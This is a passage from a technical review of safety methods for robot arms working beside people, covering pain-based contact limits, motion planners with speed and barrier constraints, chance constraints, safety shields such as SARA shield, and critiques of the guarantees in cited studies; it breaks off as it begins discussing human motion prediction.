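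Thumm and colleagues point out that the lookup method works only if the person stands still and the contact point and direction are known. If the worker turns and the gripper strikes at another angle, the reflected mass may be higher than the value the unit used. Steinecker and colleagues proposed averaging the reflected mass over all possible directions, but this gives no guarantee because the mass in some directions is higher than the average. Using the highest mass would be safer but would make the robot move more slowly.

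Tests on pig tissue also can't measure pain. A speed that leaves no mark on the tissue may still hurt a worker, so the safe motion unit does not by itself show that an arm meets the pain-based limits in Annex M.

### Who feels pain at the limit

Behrens and colleagues calculated their limits at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, the same percentile ISO used for its clamping pressure limits. Three quarters of people have a pain threshold at or below such a limit, so a contact exactly at the limit would hurt them at least slightly, and only the remaining quarter would feel no pain.

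Their model also gives the limits that other choices would produce. For a blunt impact on the back of the hand, with the bench arm's speed calculated as before:

| People who feel no pain at the limit | Force limit | Arm speed near a free hand |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (the proposed limit) | 250 N | 1.21 m/s |
| 50% | 191 N | 0.92 m/s |
| 75% | 143 N | 0.69 m/s |
| 90% | 108 N | 0.52 m/s |

The same limit also affects men and women differently. Behrens and colleagues, who assumed a workforce that is 70% male, proposed a limit of 110 N for the breastbone. Their model implies that an impact at that limit would hurt about 91% of women and 61% of men. At ISO's present limit of 280 N, it would hurt nearly everyone. These shares are rough because few people took part in the chest tests, but an integrator whose workers are mostly women has good reason to choose a lower limit.

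A defender of the 75th percentile can reply that the pain is slight, contact should be a rare accident, and injury begins at much higher loads. This is persuasive for people of average sensitivity, but less so for the most sensitive 5%, whose pain thresholds on the back of the hand are below about 89 N. A 250 N impact is at least 2.8 times their pain threshold, close to the factor of three at which bruising appears. Nobody knows whether that factor holds for individuals, since sensitive people may feel pain at lower loads without bruising more easily.

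The studies also excluded people for many health conditions, and none included children or frail elderly people, so their percentiles describe only healthy people of working age.

Annex M is informative, so an integrator may use a stricter percentile without waiting for ISO. On the bench, slowing from 1.21 to 0.69 m/s over the last half metre adds about 0.3 s to each handover, ignoring acceleration, or about two and a half minutes over an eight-hour shift with one handover a minute. The slower speed would raise the share of people who feel no pain at the limit from 25% to 75%.

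## Writing the limits into the planner

The safety-rated layer keeps the bench arm within its limits however badly the planner chooses its motions, but it can only slow or stop the arm. A planner can also choose another path, another part or another moment, so it can often keep the arm within the same limit with much less delay.

Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested a task planner that takes into account how much a safety rule will slow the robot. A UR5e arm placed small items into four boxes while a person packed and inspected nearby, and the rule cut the arm's speed in steps as the person came closer. A neural network trained on about 90 minutes of operation predicted the slowdown on the way to each box, and the planner chose the box with the smallest predicted slowdown. The safety rule stayed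 the same. The average time per task was 18.6 s, about 25% less than the 24.7 s it took when boxes were chosen at random. In a variant with fewer boxes to choose from, the reduction was about 19%. Choosing the box farthest from the person was hardly better than choosing at random, because the person often moved while the arm was on its way.

The network had to learn the rule from data because planner developers often can't look it up. According to Faroni and colleagues, risk assessment and control development usually happen separately and at different times, and manufacturers may hide the details of their safety functions. In simulation, a planner trained on an inaccurate copy of the rule, with distance thresholds 20% too large, took 9% longer than one trained with the right thresholds.

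In that experiment the planner only avoided slowdowns, and the safety layer protected the person. Other planners contain the limit itself, and their guarantees differ:

| Method | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Time scaling | The arm never exceeds the speed cap for the measured distance | The measurement is right, and the arm can slow down as fast as the cap falls |
| Hard constraints | The planned motion never breaks the limit | The person and the arm move as predicted or within assumed bounds, and a solution exists |
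| Barrier function | The arm never leaves a set of safe states | The model is right, and the motors can always make the necessary correction |
| Chance constraint | The motion keeps the limit with probability at least 1 − δ | The assumed probabilities are right |
| Constrained Markov decision process | The cost stays below a cap on average | The policy really meets the cap, and conditions in use match those in training |

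### Slowing down along a fixed path

Time scaling splits a motion into a path, which fixes where the arm goes, and a timing, which fixes when it gets there. If q(s) is the arm's posture at position s along the path, the joint speeds are

$$\dot q = \frac{dq}{ds}\,\dot s$$

Multiplying $\dot s$ by a factor between 0 and 1 slows every joint in proportion, so the arm stays on its path. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) sets the factor to

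$$\min\left(\frac{v_{max}}{v_{rh}},\,1\right)$$

where v_max is the speed that the separation rule permits at the current distance and v_rh is the arm's fastest planned approach to the person. With the worker 1.0 m away, the rule lets the bench arm approach at 0.56 m/s. If the planned motion heads straight for the worker at 1 m/s, the arm runs at 56% of its planned speed. If it moves at 60° to that line, it approaches at only 0.5 m/s and can keep its full speed.

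Only the timing changes, so an engineer who has checked the path against the bench and its fixtures doesn't have to check it again. But the arm has to wait whenever the worker stands in its way. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) therefore has the planner look for a new trajectory once the factor has dropped too far. In *Safety in human-multi robot collaborative scenarios* (2021), the arm slows down first and leaves its path only if slowing isn't enough. The 2022 method considers likely slowdowns when it chooses the path, so it can choose a longer route around the worker over a short one past the worker's hands.

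The guarantee covers only what the sensor can detect. If a worker steps out from behind a cabinet, the speed cap can drop faster than the arm can brake.

### Hard constraints on the next second of motion

In model predictive control, the planner calculates a short stretch of motion, carries out the first piece of it, and then calculates again with fresh measurements. Limits enter as constraints that every solution has to satisfy. Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, separate the arm from the person's predicted hand positions with an imaginary plane at each time step k. Their two main safety constraints are

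$$a_k^T r_k \ge b_k + d_{safe}, \qquad \dot q_N = 0$$

Here a_k and b_k give the direction and position of the plane, and r_k is any corner of the arm's simplified shape. The arm must stay at least d_safe beyond the plane, and every plan must end with the arm at rest after N steps.

The intended guarantee is "passive motion safety", meaning that the arm is at rest if a collision happens, though the worker could still walk into it. This guarantee depends on a neural network that predicts where the hand will go. If the hand goes elsewhere, the arm may hit it while moving. Lopez and colleagues accept this risk and rely on the arm's design to limit the injury. They cite an estimated 5% probability of serious injury for collisions at up to 2 m/s, which is well above any speed the contact limits would allow the bench arm near a hand or chest.

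In one of their settings, the arm speeds up to get out of the way when a person comes close. The 111 participants in their user study rated an arm that accelerated while avoiding them as more confident and smoother than one that slowed down. On the bench, though, a safety layer that monitors speed but not direction might stop the arm partway through and leave it next to the worker. The planner therefore has to account for both the value of a limit and how the safety layer measures it.

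The planner must also allow for errors in its model of the arm, because a heavy payload or a wrong friction value can cause the arm to leave its planned path. In *Robust Convex Model Predictive Control with collision avoidance guarantees for robot manipulators*, Wullt, Köhler and colleagues (2025) plan with a tube around the trajectory, wide enough to contain the arm despite these errors. In simulations of a six-joint industrial robot among obstacles, their method moved the arm faster and tolerated larger errors than the methods they compared it with. Such robust methods guarantee that the arm avoids collisions only while disturbances stay within the assumed bounds. Wide bounds slow the arm or leave the planner without a solution, and narrow ones may exclude disturbances that occur in practice.

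### Barrier functions

A control barrier function corrects the arm's commands from moment to moment. The engineer defines a function h that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the limit, and requires

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

so the margin may shrink only in proportion to what is left of it. In each cycle, the controller looks for the command u that satisfies this condition and differs least from the command u_nom that the task calls for:

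$$\min_u \; \|u - u_{nom}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

Suppose h is the distance to the worker minus 0.5 m, and γ is 2 per second. At 1.0 m, the distance may shrink at up to 1 m/s, and at 0.6 m at only 0.2 m/s, so a distance that starts above 0.5 m never falls below it. But if the worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s from 1.0 m away, the arm has to back away at 0.6 m/s. If a wall or a joint limit prevents this, no command satisfies the condition and the guarantee no longer applies.

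The designer has to decide what the controller does when no solution satisfies the limit. Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, add slack variables, which let the controller break the limit in exchange for a penalty in the optimisation. A solution then always exists, but the limit becomes a strong preference. They tested the controller against a wooden hand that a second robot moved at up to 1.0 m/s, and counted how often the arm breached its boundary. They report far fewer breaches than with standard barrier functions, which is useful but doesn't guarantee that breaches never happen.

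### A separation rule as a barrier function

Parma and colleagues built separation monitoring into a barrier function and tested it on a UR10e, an arm from Universal Robots that they hung from the ceiling. Their function is

$$h = d_{min} - C, \qquad d_{min} = \min_t \left[d_0 + \int_{0}^{t} (v_r - v_h)\,d\tau\right]$$

where d₀ is the present distance, v_r is the robot's speed away from the person and v_h is the person's speed towards the robot. The minimum covers an imagined emergency stop with the same reaction time and braking rate as the bench arm's, and the margin C is again 0.25 m.

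The barrier function starts from the person's measured speed and assumes that their measured acceleration stays constant while the robot stops, whereas the speed rule assumes that the person approaches steadily at 1.6 m/s. If a worker is standing still 1.0 m away, the speed rule lets the robot move at 0.56 m/s, while the barrier function would allow almost 1.6 m/s.

The researchers compared three controllers. The baseline stays on its path and scales its speed by the standard rule. Method I follows the task as closely as the barrier condition allows and may leave the path. Method II also has the barrier condition, but it can slow down along the path and has a limit on how far it may stray. Each controller repeated the same pick-and-place task for 15,000 s in simulation, against the same recording of a person's movements:

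| | Baseline | Method I | Method II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Target points reached | 100% | 62.9% | 92.9% |
| Mean speed, as a share of nominal | 0.15 | not applicable | 0.81 |
| Mean path error in simulation | stays on path | 38.4 mm | 14.3 mm |
| Mean path error on the real arm | stays on path | 23.2 mm | 11.3 mm |

Method I was the fastest, but it missed more than a third of its target points and swung into the operator's workspace. The researchers emphasise that Method II had a 63% smaller path error in simulation, but on the real arm the reduction was about 51%.

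These figures measure productivity and accuracy. Parma and colleagues don't report how often each controller broke the separation limit, so we can't tell from the paper whether Method II was as safe as the slow baseline. Method II did break the limit in a test on the real arm. The plot of that test shows intervals where h is negative while the arm is still moving towards the person, which the researchers call "a potentially hazardous state". They explain that the person's motion changed too quickly for the arm to reverse within its acceleration limits, and suggest a larger C. They still conclude that the framework "mathematically guarantees safety", but the guarantee holds only while some command can satisfy the barrier condition, and the plot shows that at times no command could.

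Much of both the gain and the danger comes from assuming constant acceleration. An arm moving at 1 m/s takes 0.55 s to stop. If a person who was standing still starts to accelerate at 1.65 m/s² as the arm begins to stop, they cover 0.25 m in that time, which is the whole margin. The wooden hand in the experiment by Busellato and colleagues accelerated at 3.5 m/s² up to 1.0 m/s, so it would cover 0.41 m in the same time. The controller repeats its prediction 500 times a second and would soon detect the movement, but the arm would still need time to brake. The baseline also uses 0.25 m for C, but it doesn't rely on C to absorb errors in predicted acceleration.

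The settings also raise doubts. An automatic search chose them to keep the arm fast while reducing path errors and safety violations, so safety was one goal among several. It set γ to 9.65 per second, which lets the margin shrink by about 60% in a tenth of a second. The paper gives the basic limit on straying as 4.43 rad (about 254°) per joint, with larger values for the outer joints. A limit that wide would hardly restrict the arm, so the unit may be a mistake.

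The camera and radar sensor tracked the person's position, but the method also needs acceleration, and calculating acceleration from position magnifies small errors. Parma and colleagues give no reliability grade for this chain of measurements. The optimiser also failed to find a solution in time in 0.0004% of control cycles, which at 500 cycles a second is about seven times an hour. Parma and colleagues describe maximum braking as the response to an unsolvable problem, but elsewhere report that the controller repeated its previous command when the solver failed. A single repeated command lasts only 2 ms, but a safety assessor would need to know which response applies.

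The method might still be a good planner behind a certified speed monitor. But if that monitor enforces the standard rule with 1.6 m/s, it will stop the arm whenever Method II uses the extra speed, and most of the gain will disappear. A factory could get close to 789 laps only if the safety-rated layer used the person's measured motion and the sensors were reliable enough for that.

### Chance constraints and risk allocation

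A planner that has to allow for every possible movement of the worker's hand may find no way to move at all. A chance constraint instead requires the whole motion of N steps to respect the limit with a chosen probability:

$$P(\text{no breach in steps } 1,\dots,N) \ge 1 - \delta$$

This joint probability is hard to calculate. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, describe the usual way round the problem, which relies on Boole's inequality. The probability of at least one breach is no greater than the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps, so the planner can give each step its own allowance δ_k as long as

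$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \delta_k \le \delta$$

If the position error at each step follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_k, each allowance becomes an ordinary safety margin:

$$\text{planned distance} \ge \text{limit} + \sigma_k\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta_k)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose a swing of the bench arm has 20 steps, the position error has a standard deviation of 5 cm, and δ is 1%. An even split gives each step 0.05% and a margin of 16.5 cm.

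The planner can do better by dividing δ unevenly among the steps. Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams developed this idea, called risk allocation, in 2008, and *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares it to dividing up a limited resource. If the worker's hand is near the arm in only four of the 20 steps, the planner can allocate 0.24% to each of those, which reduces the margin there to 14.1 cm. The other 16 steps get 0.0025% each and a margin of about 20 cm, which doesn't restrict the arm where there is plenty of room.

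The sum overstates the risk because errors in neighbouring steps tend to occur together, as *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) points out. In the extreme case, the hand is off its predicted course in either all 20 steps or none. Splitting a 1% limit evenly then allows each step a risk of 0.05%, and the real risk for the whole plan is also only 0.05%. Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, reduce this excess caution by running several planners with different risk limits in parallel. They estimate the risk of each plan and choose the least cautious one whose risk is below the threshold.

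If the probabilities in a planner are wrong, the robot can exceed its safety limit more often than intended. Barbosa and Löfberg assume a linear system whose disturbances are independent, normally distributed and of known size. These assumptions fit a vehicle in light wind better than a worker's hand. When Busellato and colleagues predicted hand positions up to a second ahead, their 99% intervals contained the true position only 97.6% of the time, so the hand was outside them more than twice as often as expected.

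Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties*, replace the assumption of normal errors with a bound that holds for any error distribution with a known mean and variance. In their experiment, a UR5e arm with a tying tool joined two steel bars while a worker held them, with the probability of collision limited to 10%.

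The total risk combines the risk that a person's arm is not where the model places it with the risk, in each planning cycle, that the robot is outside its predicted shape. With an example value of 0.1% per cycle for the robot's risk and six cycles a second, that risk alone uses about five of the ten percentage points allowed for an 8.3 s motion.

The guarantee also seems weaker than the paper suggests. The risk map bounds the probability that an obstacle covers any single point, but a tool occupies many points at once and sweeps through many more as it moves. The probability that it touches the worker during a motion can therefore be higher than the bound, but the proof includes the obstacle's share only once for the whole motion.

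### A cap on average cost

A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of states, actions and rewards in which each next state depends on the present state and action, partly by chance. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c for undesirable events. The planner looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises reward while keeping the expected total cost below a cap d:

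$$\max_\pi \; E\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

Suppose the planner for the bench arm measures how many newtons each contact is over the 280 N limit, and must keep the average excess to at most 1 N per handover. A policy that presses the worker's hand with 281 N every time meets this cap. So does a policy that never touches the worker in 599 handovers and then strikes a trapped hand with 880 N in the next one, which is about the force the spring model gives when the arm traps a hand at 0.93 m/s. At one handover a minute, the second policy would strike a hand this hard every ten hours on average.

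Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, looked for this problem in policies trained with five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, with a cost cap of 25 per run. In the worst tenth of runs, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the cap. Most of the policies also exceeded the cap on average, because the usual training method penalises excess cost but doesn't guarantee that the policy stays below the cap.

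One remedy is to cap the average over the worst runs (the conditional value at risk). *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) does this for mobile robots. On the bench, the worst tenth of 600 handovers would have an average excess of 10 N, so a 1 N cap on this measure would rule out the second policy. The measure still spreads a 600 N excess over 60 handovers, so it limits very rare blows poorly. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead turns the remaining budget into a limit on each action, which addresses single blows more directly.

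Some planners use penalties instead of a cap. In *A Task-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Task-Motion Planner for Safe Human-Robot Cooperation*, Liu, de Winter and colleagues (2025) subtract weighted penalties for collisions and replanning from the reward for finishing a task. A large enough reward can outweigh these penalties, so they don't guarantee by themselves that the robot will avoid collisions. The system also uses a separate motion planner to check the path for collisions with the person's arms.

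### How researchers choose δ or a cost cap

The values vary widely. Meng and colleagues used 30% in a simulation and 10% beside a real worker. They call the threshold "user-defined" and give no reason for either value. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) uses 1% for each action. Tetteh and Fleming applied a cap of 25 to all eight of their tasks, although a unit of cost meant contact with a hazard in some and excessive speed in others. None of these works appears to derive its value from the injury a breach would cause.

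A round number is a reasonable limit in a paper about an algorithm, since any such number can show whether the algorithm respects it. But an integrator who copies the number is using a limit that nobody chose with a worker in mind. The percentage may apply to each action or to the whole motion, and a limit of 1% per action allows a total risk of up to 15% over a motion with 15 actions.

If a certified stop protects the worker, the integrator can choose δ by counting lost time. Suppose each breach stops the bench arm for 5 s. Raising δ from 1% to 10% per swing then adds at most 0.45 s of expected waiting, which is worthwhile if the smaller margins save more than that on each swing. Without the stop, the integrator would have to justify δ by how badly and how often a breach could hurt someone.

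## Checking every motion before it runs

A planner with a built-in safety limit still relies on unproven assumptions, such as that its solver will always finish in time or that it has correctly predicted how a worker's hand will move. A safety shield removes the need to trust the planner by checking each planned motion before it reaches the motors. If the check fails, the shield replaces the motion with a failsafe trajectory, a prepared motion that brings the robot to a state known to be safe, usually standstill. The planner can then be a neural network or any other unverified program, because people's safety depends on the much smaller checker.

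Thumm and colleagues developed such a shield for robot arms, called SARA shield, at the Technical University of Munich. IEEE Transactions on Robotics accepted their paper in 2026.

### One cycle of SARA shield

On the team's Schunk arm, a cycle takes 6 ms and has four steps:

1. The shield takes the next 6 ms of the planner's motion and appends a failsafe trajectory, which brakes the arm to a standstill along the same path.
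2. It computes reachable sets for the whole time until standstill. The arm's set contains every place that its links could be, allowing for small errors in following the path. The person's set contains every place that each body part could get to at an assumed top speed.
3. It tests whether any link's set overlaps any body part's set during the same interval of time.
4. If nothing overlaps, the arm carries out the 6 ms of planned motion. Otherwise it follows the failsafe trajectory from the last check that passed.

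Nobody can compute the exact reachable set of most systems, so the shield uses larger sets that enclose it and have simple shapes, mainly capsules (cylinders with rounded ends). The extra size may make the shield stop the arm unnecessarily, but it can't make the shield miss a possible collision.

Suppose the bench arm is moving towards the worker's hand at 1 m/s, and the shield's measurement of the hand is up to 0.15 s old and 2 cm off. Counting the measurement's age, one cycle of planned motion and 0.4 s of braking, the hand has 0.556 s to move. At 1.6 m/s it could cover 0.89 m, while the arm covers about 0.21 m before it stops. With the 2 cm error added, the check passes if the measured distance is at least 1.12 m. If the worker stands still and the checks start at 1.15 m, six of them pass and the seventh fails. The arm then brakes along the path the sixth check verified. If the worker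 steps back in the meantime, a later check can pass and the arm can speed up again.

### Why a safe start stays safe

The proof works by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe because a stationary arm can't run into anyone. Now suppose the arm begins a cycle with a verified way to stop. If the new check passes, the arm carries out one step and reaches the start of a failsafe trajectory that the shield has just verified. If the check fails, the arm still has the previous failsafe trajectory, which the shield verified against everything the person could do before the arm comes to rest. Either way, the arm begins the next cycle with a verified way to stop.

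The planner doesn't appear in this argument, so a bad plan can waste time but can't defeat the check. The argument does need several premises:

| Premise | What could break it on the bench |
|---|---|
| No body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | The worker snatches at a part |
| The sensors measure the person's position with a bounded error and delay | The arm hides the worker's hand from the sensors |
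| The arm follows its planned path within a bounded error | The payload is heavier than the model assumes |
| The arm can always brake to a standstill, and standstill is safe | The brakes wear out, or the arm stops with a hand trapped under it |
| The model includes every fixed object that could trap someone | Someone leaves a crate on the bench |
| The person doesn't actively move into a painful contact | The worker lunges for a falling part |

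The shield's speed assumption is less cautious than ISO 13855, the standard it comes from. The standard gives 2.0 m/s for hands, and a hand moving at that speed for 0.556 s travels 0.22 m farther than the shield allows for. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) use 2.0 m/s in a camera-based version of the shield. But they removed all faster movements from their test data, so the tests can't show what happens when someone exceeds that speed.

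A stopped robot isn't always safe either. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) cites research which found that most accidents between people and robots involve crushing a person against an object. Shutting down the robot in such an accident leaves the person stuck. SARA shield limits only the first peak of force, so a separate reaction has to release a trapped hand. In the experiments, a force sensor on the arm triggered this reaction within 100 ms.

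### Trapped and free contacts

A shield that ruled out all contact would never let the bench arm finish a handover. SARA shield therefore also accepts a motion if contact is possible but the arm would have little enough energy when it happens. For each link and body part, the condition is

$$\mathcal{O}_h \cap \mathcal{O}_r = \varnothing \quad \text{or} \quad T_r < T_{max}$$

Here $\mathcal{O}_h$ and $\mathcal{O}_r$ are the places the body part and the link could occupy, and T_r is the kinetic energy the arm could bring to a contact with that link. The limit T_max depends on the body part, the shape of the link or tool, and whether the contact could trap the body part (a constrained contact).

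The shield starts by assuming that the arm could trap a body part if its reachable set touches the arm and also touches a fixed object or another link. Beside a bench that is nearly always the case, so the shield excludes trapping under three further conditions:

- The gap stays wider than the body part.
- No point on the link is moving towards the opposite surface.
- The robot's construction prevents the two links from closing on anything.

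The check has to cover more than the point of the link nearest the bench, because one end of a turning link can rise while the other comes down on a hand. If the arm could trap several body parts together, such as one hand on top of the other, the shield adds their thicknesses and uses the lowest of their limits. The thicknesses cover 95% of people, so someone has to tell the system about an unusually large user.

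Thumm and colleagues take the limits for blunt shapes from ISO's contact limits and most of those for sharp shapes from injury experiments. For the hand, they give the bench arm the following top speeds if its effective mass is 12 kg:

| Shape that hits the hand | Trapped hand | Free hand |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J, 0.29 m/s | 0.49 J, 0.29 m/s |
| Wedge | 0.05 J, 0.09 m/s | 2.0 J, 0.58 m/s |
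| Edge | 0.02 J, 0.06 m/s | 0.375 J, 0.25 m/s |
| Sheet | 0.11 J, 0.14 m/s | 0.9 J, 0.39 m/s |

The shield is very cautious when a blunt tool might hit a free hand. ISO's spring model allows 1.35 m/s in that case because a light hand absorbs only a small part of the arm's energy, whereas the shield's calculation includes all of it.

The limits for sharp shapes are harder to defend. They allow a wedge to hit a free hand with four times the energy of a blunt tool, apparently because the wedge limit is based on the start of skin damage and the blunt limit on the start of pain. A contact within the wedge limit could therefore hurt the worker without cutting the skin. An integrator who also wants to avoid pain would need a lower limit.

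The energy check also ignores the person's speed, and Thumm and colleagues say most methods of this kind do the same. If a hand hits a stationary arm fast enough, the collision can exceed the energy limit, just as it can exceed the force limits.

### How much faster the arm could work

To compare methods, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people stacking blocks, solving a puzzle, driving screws and assembling parts in the arm's workspace while the arm stood still. They then simulated the arm doing a pick-and-place task among the recorded movements. The table gives the share of its motion that the arm completed with a blunt tool, relative to an arm without safety limits.

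| Method | Motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Never move faster than 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Use reachable sets to stop at the last moment before contact is possible | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% |
| Safe motion unit, which looks up permitted speeds from injury data | 83.4% |
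| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The jump from 6.8% to 92.6% is a poor measure of the gain in an ordinary factory, because the people worked inside the stop zone almost all the time and no integrator would choose a fixed stop zone for such a job. The gain over the safe motion unit, about nine percentage points, better shows what the new method adds. The team also ran the real arm beside people who could see it move. The arm completed 93.7% of its motion with SARA shield and 55.9% with the method that stops before any contact.

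Distinguishing trapped from free contact raised the blunt-tool result from 82.3% to 92.6%. It should have made no difference, because the published blunt-tool limits for each body part are the same for both types of contact. Thumm and colleagues don't explain the increase. The simulation may have used different limits from those in the paper.

### What the collision tests measured

To test contacts that trap a body part, the team drove the arm into a device that measures force and imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They tested each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts five times, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. They entered the position of the imitation body part by hand, so the test covered the arm's speed and energy but not the tracking of people.

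To test free contacts, the team had a stiff gripper strike a stiff pendulum and calculated the pendulum's energy from the height of its swing. They set energy limits from 0.1 to 0.7 J and used pendulums of about 1.1 to 6.1 kg. The pendulum's energy never exceeded the limit. In the faster impacts it was far below the limit, which the team says might mean that their assumption of an elastic contact is incorrect.

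That remark weakens the test more than they acknowledge. The arm's reflected mass, its effective mass in a collision, was about 4.3 kg. In an elastic collision, a pendulum of the same mass would take up all the arm's energy. If the gripper and the pendulum moved on together after the impact, the pendulum would take up only a quarter. So an arm with too much energy could produce a swing that looks safe.

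By conservation of energy, the pendulum can't gain more energy than the arm had unless the motors push further. Thumm and colleagues argue the reverse, that the arm's energy can't exceed the pendulum's. They also point out that the energy passed to the pendulum was below the limit. But some of the arm's energy instead goes into deforming whatever it hits, which in an accident would include the worker's hand.

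### Simplex, SOTER and generated rules

Engineers were putting simple, trusted software beside complex software long before SARA shield. In *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) describe a method from Carnegie Mellon University for safely changing a control system's software while it runs. Crenshaw (2008) summarises a later paper by Lui Sha, which describes Simplex as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one.

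*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) is a programming framework built around this idea and tried on drones. At regular intervals of length Δ, a decision module checks whether any command could take the drone out of the safe states within 2Δ. If so, a verified safe controller takes over. The module looks two intervals ahead so that the safe controller runs at least once before the drone can leave the safe states. The fast controller takes over again once the drone is well inside the safe states.

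On one test route, the drone took 10 s with the fast controller alone, which could cause collisions, 24 s with the safe controller alone and 14 s with SOTER. SOTER requires only the range of commands the fast controller can give, so it has to allow for the worst of them. SARA shield checks only the motion the arm is about to carry out, so it can let the bench arm retreat quickly from the worker without allowing for a sudden reversal.

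Simpler monitors follow fixed rules, such as braking when a speed nears its limit. *SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) generates these rules from a hazard analysis. The engineer turns each hazard into a condition that must always hold, and lists what the monitor can measure and do. A model checker, a program that searches every state of a simplified model, then looks for responses that keep the robot out of states that violate these conditions but still let it reach all the others.

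Masson describes how this worked on a mobile KUKA robot with an arm. The hazard analysis produced 13 conditions, and the monitor could handle seven of them. One was that the arm must not be extended while the platform drives fast. The search found no solution using only the brakes, because braking near the speed limit would also have prevented fast driving with the arm folded. So the engineers had to give the monitor a way to block the arm from extending.

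The monitor couldn't enforce another of the rules, so the engineers weakened it. The robot was not supposed to tilt a box of parts beyond a certain angle, but the monitor couldn't stop an already tilted gripper from picking one up. The engineers limited the rule to places outside the storage area, where parts would fall farther. A lock on the gripper would have let them keep the original rule.

The method also has trouble with complicated surroundings. The model of an airport maintenance robot that had to avoid obstacles contained 94 states one step away from a collision, and the search was too large for the tool. The engineers instead wrote the rules by hand and used the model checker to confirm them.

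### Shields and ordinary monitors compared

An industrial controller usually has a speed or zone monitor, which is much simpler than any of these.

| | Speed or zone monitor | SARA shield |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The present speed, or whether a zone is clear | The next motion and the stop that would follow it |
| What it needs | A speed limit or the borders of a zone | The position of each body part, and models of the arm, tool and surroundings |
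| How it treats people | As anything that enters the zone | As separate body parts with different limits |
| Stated failure rate | Available for certified products | None given for the complete system |

Thumm and colleagues criticise zone monitors for treating every object as a person and leaving room for a full arm span. These assumptions also make a zone monitor robust. It doesn't have to recognise hands, so it can't misclassify them, and a crate on the bench doesn't invalidate its model.

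The paper on SARA shield calls the method certifiable because it accounts for delays and uses formal proofs. But under ISO 13849-1, a safety function also needs suitable hardware and a known failure rate. The camera-based version has only one channel, so it can't meet category 3 by itself. Adding a certified monitor beside the shield would remove most of the extra speed, as it would with the barrier-function controller of Parma and colleagues. The integrator would therefore have to build the shield itself to the required performance level.

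Some shields correct a motion instead of stopping it. *X-Safe* (2026) computes regions of joint positions that are probably free of collisions and adjusts a learned planner's actions to stay inside them. Its safety constraints cover collisions of the arm with itself and with stationary or nearly stationary objects, such as a workbench, so it is not useful for protecting workers.

### Late data and false alarms

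Even when a check works correctly, a robot can crash if its safe controller runs too late. Desai and colleagues simulated their drone for 104 hours. The safe controller took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer didn't run the safe controller in time. The proof assumed that the controller would run on time. The researchers believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes, but they hadn't yet tested this.

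SARA shield's calculation takes 0.41 ms on average, so the sensors are the more likely cause of delay. The camera-based version needs a median of 66 ms to predict a person's movement, and a hand moving at 2.0 m/s covers 13 cm in that time. Half of the predictions take longer, so the shield needs a guaranteed maximum prediction time, which its developers leave to future work.

False alarms do harm more slowly. Each one stops the arm and gives someone a reason to relax the check. The camera-based version rejects images that don't resemble its training data. Under the strictest setting in the tests, the record of the person's recent positions was unusable 16.6% of the time. Reusing earlier predictions in place of rejected images lowered this to 12.6%, but the statistical guarantee doesn't cover reused predictions.

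Someone tired of needless stops at the bench could lower the assumed hand speed from 1.6 to 1.0 m/s. The arm could then keep moving at full speed until the hand was 0.78 m away instead of 1.12 m. Every check would still pass, but the proof would hold only for workers whose hands never move faster than 1.0 m/s. The assumed speed therefore needs the same protection against changes as a speed limit in a safety-rated controller.

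## Predicting people and bounding the chance of error

SARA shield surrounds a hand with a ball that grows at the assumed top speed in every direction. At 2.0 m/s, the ball's radius grows by 0.8 m in 0.4 s. The robot arm has to stay out of the whole ball, even though a worker reaching for a part is very unlikely to move the hand backwards.

An engineer can instead predict where the hand is going and surround the prediction with a smaller region that covers most errors. The worst-case ball needs no data about the worker, and it misses the hand only if the worker exceeds the assumed speed or the sensor misplaces the hand. The predicted region sometimes misses the hand even when every component works, so its designer has to know how often. The designer estimates that rate from recordings, and the estimate applies to the bench only if the worker there moves much like the people recorded.

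### Goal-driven models with adjustable confidence

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, modelled a walking person as someone heading for a goal. The probability that a person at position x takes the step u is

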